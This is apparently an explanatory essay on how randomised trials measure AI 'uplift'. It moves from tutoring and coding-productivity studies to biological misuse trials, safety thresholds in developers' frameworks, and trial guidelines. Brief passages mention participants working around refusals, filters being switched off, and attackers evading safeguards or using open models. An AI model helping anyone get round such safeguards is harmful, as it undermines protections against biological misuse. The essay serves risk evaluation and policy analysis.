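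The pupils differed too. In Sierra Leone, those who started with higher maths scores gained more, so Tennessee's struggling pupils might have gained less even from identical lessons. Within the Sierra Leone trial, the estimated effect of the same tool and lesson plan was about 0.35 SD in grade 8 but slightly negative in grade 7.

We can't be confident that the effects of access differed between Sierra Leone and Tennessee, because the confidence intervals overlap. The 95% interval in Sierra Leone runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, and the second-year interval in Tennessee runs from roughly zero to 0.16.

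In Tennessee, some evidence suggests that the tutor contributed little. An hour of practice with Khan Academy raised scores about as much as earlier research had found for the same software without AI. Pupils who chatted more with the tutor also did no better once Oreopoulos and Low adjusted for how many skills each pupil had mastered. But this second comparison is weak evidence, because a good tutor would help mainly by getting pupils to master more skills, and the adjustment removes that benefit.

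Randomising only the tutor is a better way to separate its effect from that of the software. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* did this with more than 6,000 pupils in the same Tennessee district, all using another practice platform. Pupils given the AI tutor worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but got a higher share of them right. This design still estimates the effect of having access to the tutor, not the effect of using it.

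More use may not be enough to raise achievement, either. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial of a reading platform in which human tutors encouraged pupils to use it. The pupils used it more, but their achievement did not rise.

### What "AI allowed" meant for software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that randomised tasks instead of people. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks they wanted to do on their own software projects, and the researchers randomly marked each of the 246 tasks "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed". When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it would not help.

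Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. This is an effect of access, and the researchers did not publish a complier effect. They labeled some of the screen recordings, in which developers used AI in about 84% of cases where it was allowed and in three of 54 where it was banned. If those rates hold for the whole trial, access raised AI use by about 78 percentage points, and using AI added roughly 25% to the time taken on tasks where developers would use it only if allowed.

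Becker and colleagues explain that an optional tool can still slow people down if they don't notice that it is doing so. The developers in their trial expected AI to save 24% of their time and afterwards believed that it had saved 20%. Some also said they used AI more than was productive because they were in a study, but the data did not show clearly whether this affected the result.

### Developers who would not work without AI

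METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that access to AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

Some developers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also deterred some people. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. These choices came before randomisation, so the comparison was fair for the tasks that remained, but the trial probably missed many of the people and tasks for which AI helps most.

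Other developers left tasks unfinished after learning that they could not use AI, and one finished none of these tasks. This is a more serious problem because the tasks completed with AI then differ from those completed without it. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each without AI and two that take 20 hours each, and AI halves the time each task takes. With AI, the ten tasks average 2.8 hours. Without it, they would average 5.6 hours, but if the developer abandons the two long ones, the average falls to 2. AI then appears to make tasks take 40% longer. Adjusting for how long developers expected each task to take, as Becker and colleagues did, would reduce this error but might not remove it.

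METR also found that developers struggled to report their time when they worked on something else while an AI agent ran. It is considering running shorter trials with better pay, using fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing.

### Larger studies of coding assistants

Becker and colleagues also list three field experiments by Cui and others, published together in 2025, which found that AI coding tools raised output by 26%. Comparing that figure with METR's 19% requires checking which effect each one measures. The outcomes also differ, because Cui and co-authors counted pull requests (completed batches of code), and developers with AI might simply split their work into smaller batches.

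*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) uses records from 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks. It estimates that, for the same amount of coding time, engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their weeks of heaviest Copilot use than in weeks when they did not use it. Comparing engineers with themselves removes stable differences such as diligence, but not everything that changes from week to week. The researchers did test several explanations of that second kind, including easier tasks and smaller pull requests. The study did not randomise access, so it has no intention-to-treat effect to compare with this estimate.

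### What carries over to misuse trials

How much people use AI in offices and schools is a poor guide to how much someone planning an attack would use it. Taobao's agents had other customers waiting, and the Tennessee pupils had not chosen to be in a remedial class. An attacker has chosen the goal and may have months to pursue it. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is "ready to go" for a keen student, but that most students don't use it that way. If volunteers in a misuse trial use the model little, that does not show that a determined person would also use it little.

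A determined attacker won't necessarily use AI well, though. The developers in METR's trial were experts working on their own projects, and they still misjudged whether AI was saving them time. An attacker could make the same mistake and lose weeks following bad advice.

The trials also differed in how people started using the AI. Alibaba's assistant offered suggestions without waiting for a question, and teachers in Sierra Leone wrote the opening prompts. A lone attacker with a chatbot has to work out what to ask, but in a group, a skilled AI user might help the others with this, as a teacher would.

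Misuse trials are also much too small to copy Alibaba's analysis if take-up is low. If access had raised AI use in the biology trial by only 25 percentage points, as it did at Alibaba, the confidence interval for the effect of AI use on cell culture would have been almost 120 points wide.

The Tennessee method of measuring use would transfer well to laboratory trials. Matching messages to mistakes shows whether people turned to the AI when they needed help, which a total prompt count can't show. A laboratory trial could record how often participants consulted the model after a failed attempt, and whether they then changed what they did.

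Misuse trials will probably have METR's recruitment problem too. Their participants usually can't choose their tasks, but they can refuse to spend weeks without AI, or leave when they learn that they are in the internet arm. The heaviest and most skilled AI users may be the most likely to do so. Better pay or shorter trials would help keep them, but shorter trials would also give participants less time to learn to use the model well.

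## Which effect answers which policy question

Companies and governments use uplift trials to make decisions about people who were not in the trials. Those people may use AI more or less than the participants did, and they may have other tools they can use instead. Before applying a trial's result, decision-makers need to know which effect their decision depends on and whether the trial estimated it.

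### From take-up in a trial to take-up after release

An intention-to-treat effect describes what offering a model did at the trial's own level of take-up. The effect of releasing the model will be different if take-up is different. The dilution formula gives a simple conversion:

effect of access after release = intention-to-treat effect in the trial × (difference in take-up after release ÷ difference in take-up in the trial)

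The difference in take-up after release is the share of people who would use the AI if the company released it, minus the share who would use equivalent AI anyway. The table assumes that this second share is zero and that nobody in the trial's internet arm used AI.

| Intention-to-treat effect | Take-up in the trial | Complier effect | Take-up after release | Predicted effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
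| 5 points | 95% | 5.3 points | 30% | 1.6 points |
| 5 points | 50% | 10 points | 95% | 9.5 points |

Both trials found a 5-point effect, but one prediction is six times the other.

The conversion also assumes that new users benefit as much as the trial's compliers did. In the second row, another 45% of people start using the AI after its release. If they gain only 4 points each, perhaps because the people with the most to gain had already tried it, the effect of access is 5 + 0.45 × 4 = 6.8 points. If they gain 15 points each, the effect is about 11.8 points. We can't tell from the trial which figure is right, because these people did not use the AI during it.

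A similar problem arises when take-up falls. In the first row, the 30% who still use the AI might be the people it helps most. If they gain 12 points each, the effect after release is 3.6 points instead of 1.6. Researchers could check for this by estimating the effect separately for people with more and less experience of AI, but most misuse trials are too small for this to work well.

For ordinary tasks, companies can sometimes avoid the conversion. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested studying staged product releases, because the early and late groups differ in access under real conditions. This works poorly for misuse, because a company can't readily observe how many of its users complete an attack.

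### Matching the effect to the decision

The table lists five decisions. A trained model has open weights if its developer has published the files that make it up, which lets anyone run and modify it.

| Decision | People who matter | Expected take-up | Available substitutes | Effect wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model to the public | Anyone who might attempt misuse, including many beginners | Uneven | Search engines and rival models | Effect of offering access, converted to the take-up expected after release |
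| Restricting access to a model | People who would lose it | High, if they already use it | The best model they could still get | Effect of use compared with that substitute |
| Releasing open weights | Anyone who downloads the model, now or later | May rise for years | Older open models and later ones | Effect of future, more skilled use without safeguards |
| Setting safeguards | People seeking harmful help | High, though refusals may put some off | Models with weaker safeguards | Effect of use with safeguards on, compared with safeguards off |
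| Judging whether a determined actor could succeed | A few highly motivated people or teams | Almost complete | Everything else, including human experts | Success rate with sustained, skilled use, as well as uplift |

For a decision about general release, the relevant average is over people who might attempt an attack. An average over all of the model's users would be close to zero, because hardly any of them will ever attempt one. Even a modest effect on each potential attacker can matter if there are enough attempts. If ten groups try independently and each has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. If AI raises each group's chance to 10%, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 65%.

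If people can switch to another model, restricting one model changes less than a trial against the internet alone would suggest. Suppose people complete a task 10% of the time with a search engine, 22% of the time with the best rival model and 30% of the time with the model in question. A trial comparing the model with a search engine would show an uplift of 20 percentage points, but taking the model away would lower its users' success rate by only 8 points if they all switched to the rival.

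Comparing each model only with its rivals can hide the cumulative effect of AI. If three successive models each add 8 points, each release looks modest, although together they add 24. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. Comparing each model with the resources of a fixed year shows the cumulative change but may become unrealistic as other tools improve, a trade-off that the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) also describes. A company deciding whether to restrict one model needs to know the 8 points that model adds, while a government deciding how to respond to AI in general needs the cumulative 24.

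A developer who releases open weights can't take them back, so the decision depends on what people will do with the model in later years. The METR essay by one of the biology trial's researchers proposes running large trials about twice a year and relying on cheaper tests in between. It limits this proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model it hosts. It also points out that other developers may take months to build tools that make a model more useful.

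Suppose that in the first year, 30% of would-be attackers use an open model and gain 5 points each. By the third year, 90% use it and gain 15 points each, because they have better tools and more practice. The effect of access grows from 1.5 points to 13.5, although the model is the same. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to vary such conditions within a trial where they can, including users' training, the surrounding software, computing power, fine-tuning and opportunities for repeated practice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) adds that combining AI agents with specialised biological tools may create capabilities that tests of either alone would miss.

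Researchers need a trial arm with the safeguards on to measure what the safeguards achieve. If 10% of people succeed with the internet, 30% with an unprotected model and 14% with a protected one, the safeguards remove 16 of the 20 points of uplift. That result applies to people who try as hard as the participants did to get round refusals. A more persistent user might recover much of the lost uplift.

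The METR essay distinguishes when a developer should start building safeguards from when those safeguards must work reliably. Because safeguards take months to build, a developer could reasonably start when a few skilled users show large gains, well before a trial finds an average effect among beginners.

Uplift alone can't show whether a determined actor would succeed. A rise in the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5% is a fivefold increase, but the person would still almost certainly fail. Someone with an 80% chance without AI is dangerous even if AI adds nothing. In the biology trial, a few novices in the internet arm completed the core tasks without AI.

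Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as performance with AI divided by performance without it. They treat an infinite ratio, which occurs when people can't do a task at all without AI, as a sign of a new capability that calls for the closest scrutiny. But some people may be able to do the task even if nobody in a trial succeeds without AI. If none of 76 people in an internet arm succeed, the true success rate could still be nearly 4%.

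A determined actor can also choose another pathway. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on pathways that researchers did not study. An average effect on a fixed task can therefore miss the pathway on which AI helps most.

### Does the intention-to-treat effect understate misuse risk?

The argument that it does has three premises:

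1. Determined attackers would use AI heavily.
2. Heavy use helps more than the typical use in a trial.
3. The complier effect measures the benefit of heavy use.

If all three were true, analysts who want to know about determined attackers could simply quote the complier effect.

The first premise is plausible but not certain. A determined attacker has a strong motive and may have months to learn. Some attackers might avoid a company's chatbot for fear that the company would report them, but they could run an open model on their own computers instead. Trials offer little direct evidence because researchers have to use volunteers in place of attackers.

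The second premise is probably true of *skilled* use. Novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues often did worse than the models working alone, so they could have gained more by using the models better. It is less clear that using the models more helps, since the biology trial was too small to show whether heavier users did better.

The third premise is false because the complier effect corrects for people who never used the AI, but not for people who used it little or badly.

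Suppose 95 of 100 people in the AI arm use the model, nobody in the internet arm does, and the intention-to-treat effect is 5 points. The complier effect is then 5 divided by 0.95, or about 5.3 points. Every user could have gained 5.3 points, or five expert users could have gained 40 points each while the other 90 gained about 3.3. The complier effect is the same in both cases, although the second is far more worrying. A stricter definition of use wouldn't solve this, because it would attribute the light users' gains to the heavy users.

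A trial may well understate what a determined attacker could do, but rescaling its estimate to account for non-use does not correct the error. To estimate the effect of heavy, skilled use, researchers have to get people to use the AI that way, for example by randomly assigning training or adding a trained-user arm.

### Why a trial might overstate the risk

Participants may also use AI more, and more effectively, than real attackers would. Researchers pay them to keep working and often teach them to use the models. In the Anthropic trial described by the Future of Life Institute, for example, participants were contractors from SepalAI and Mercor. With the safety filters turned off, participants also avoid the refusals that might make a real attacker give up.

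Researchers also supply participants with things that AI can't easily provide. The Frontier Model Forum notes that information alone may not be enough to create a biological threat, because people also need laboratories and dangerous materials. Suppose access to AI raises the success rate by 5 percentage points among people who have a laboratory, and only one in five would-be attackers could get one. If nobody succeeds without a laboratory, the average effect across all would-be attackers is 1 point. It would be larger if AI also helped people get one.

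Some of these points have good answers. An attacker may be able to get round the filters or use an open model without them. The biology trial gave participants four hours of training, while an attacker could practise for months. Participants paid by the hour also have less reason to succeed than someone committed to an attack. Researchers could pay bonuses for success, but Paskov and colleagues point out that strong incentives also tempt people in the internet arm to cheat.

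According to the METR essay, we don't yet know whether trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect on biology. The answer probably depends on the actor. A trial with the filters off is likely to overstate the effect for an impatient beginner using a well-protected chatbot, while a trial of ordinary volunteers is more likely to understate it for a patient team with a laboratory, an open model and a skilled AI user.

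### Are novices the right people to study?

Some critics object that novice trials study the wrong users, because experts may benefit from a new model before beginners do. Developers who wait for trial evidence of uplift among novices may learn about the danger too late. Critics also point to past attackers with scientific training, such as members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

Whether AI adds more successes among novices or experts depends partly on how many there are of each. The usual argument for focusing on novices is that there are far more of them. Suppose AI raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% for each of 1,000 novices, and from 20% to 40% for each of two experts. It then adds one expected success among the novices and 0.4 among the experts. With only 100 novices, it adds 0.1 among them, and the experts matter more. Nobody knows the true numbers, so it isn't safe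 to ignore either group.

The complier effect cannot settle this dispute. It adjusts for how many participants used AI, but the participants are still novices. The studied group can also be narrow. For the biological scenarios, Gupta and colleagues required at least one relevant college-level course but excluded anyone who had completed a degree in the field, so their results do not directly cover trained biologists or people with no scientific training.

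Experts are harder to study than novices. They vary more. According to the METR essay, they are also likely to be harder to recruit, and success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. One option is to have each expert do similar tasks with and without AI, in random order, although learning could still carry over from one task to the next.

### What developers' safety frameworks measure

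The Frontier Model Forum found that its members had largely agreed on one biological threshold, which is whether a model can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The table summarises each company's wording in May 2025. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Company | What the threshold covered | Closest effect |
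|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Expert-level instruction that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a CBRN weapon | Effect of use, with a high success rate |
| Anthropic | What attackers could achieve with full model access, funding and up to a year, compared with 2023-level online resources | Effect of sustained use |
| Google DeepMind | Whether people could use the model to "significantly assist" a low-resourced actor | Effect of capable use |
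| Meta | Whether small groups with low or moderate skill could carry out complex laboratory work | Success rate of a team using AI |
| Microsoft | "Meaningful uplift" to people at several levels of skill | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Whether the model "can provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Effect of capable use |

Most of these thresholds describe what a model *can* help someone do, which is closer to the effect of good use than of average use. None specifies an intention-to-treat effect. Anthropic's 2025 wording is the clearest example because it allowed the imagined attacker up to a year, whereas participants in the biology trial had at most 156 hours with the models.

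Trials often measure the effect of access instead. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes a laboratory study that tests whether "access" to a leading model improves novices' success rate. Gupta and colleagues also define their question in terms of model access, although one of their criteria concerns how often users would succeed. An access trial can provide evidence for a threshold about capable use, since a large average effect shows that a model can help, but a small average effect is weaker evidence that the model can't help.

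The thresholds also leave open how much uplift is "significant". The Forum notes that nobody has settled this, and it recommends basing decisions on several kinds of evidence instead of a single test. Crossing the shared threshold should mainly prompt further assessment or safeguards.

Some of the wording has changed since May 2025, so the table should not be read as Anthropic's current policy. Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. The February rewrite also introduced reports that quantify risk across all the company's deployed models. Quantifying that risk requires estimates of how many people would misuse the models as well as how much each would gain.

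OpenAI (2026) still treats its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) as the foundation of its approach. It now also publishes a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit California's AI safety law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU code comes closer to realistic best-case use. It lists human uplift studies as a possible evaluation method, and developers who sign it agree to draw out a model's capabilities as skillfully as realistic misusers would.

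OpenAI has sometimes acted before it had clear evidence of an effect. In *ChatGPT agent*, a safety report on an agent product, OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it still activated the safeguards for that level of risk. In a later announcement about hacking, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical capabilities.

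Under a rule like this, the top of the plausible range matters more than the best estimate. The upper limit of about 2.6 from Hong and colleagues could therefore reassure a company about offering the same models to similar people, but not about expert use. The rule may also lead developers to restrict useful models because nobody has run a trial large enough to rule out a large effect.

### What the 2026 guidelines recommend

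*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the intention-to-treat effect as the primary analysis and the complier effect as a sensitivity check. Its glossary explains their roles better. The intention-to-treat effect suits decisions about deploying AI widely when take-up will vary, and the complier effect describes people who engage with the system.

The intention-to-treat effect is a sensible main analysis for a trial, but only a starting point for policy, because take-up may change.

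The guidelines also include a template for stating results, with spaces for the population, the type of AI access, the effect, the comparison and the study period. A space for take-up would make it more useful, because readers could then do the conversion themselves. For the parking trial, the statement might read, "Among these volunteers, a chatbot login raised the share of successful appeals by 12 points compared with web search alone, and 60% of those offered the login used it."

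According to the guidelines, the framework still needs expert review and pilot testing before anyone uses it to inform policy. The standard of evidence is one point that deserves review. The guidelines call for a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, since early false positives could mislead the field. Vaccaro and colleagues worry more about missing a dangerous effect, so they keep the usual 0.05 threshold but want at least 95% power.

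Detecting the parking chatbot's 20-point effect at full take-up requires about 100 people per arm with a p-value threshold of 0.005 and 80% power, or about 98 with a threshold of 0.05 and 95% power. The first trial would miss the effect one time in five, compared with one in twenty for the second, but it would raise a false alarm about a useless chatbot only 0.5% of the time instead of 5%. The second standard seems better for a decision about catastrophic misuse, because a missed danger would usually do more harm than a false alarm.

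Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out effects beyond a limit chosen in advance. The limit must apply to the effect that the policy question is about. Suppose a developer wants to rule out a gain of 10 points among people who use the AI because they were offered it. If take-up differs between the arms by 50 percentage points, the trial has to show that the intention-to-treat effect is below 5 points. Ruling out a 10-point gain from expert use would require a trial with expert users.
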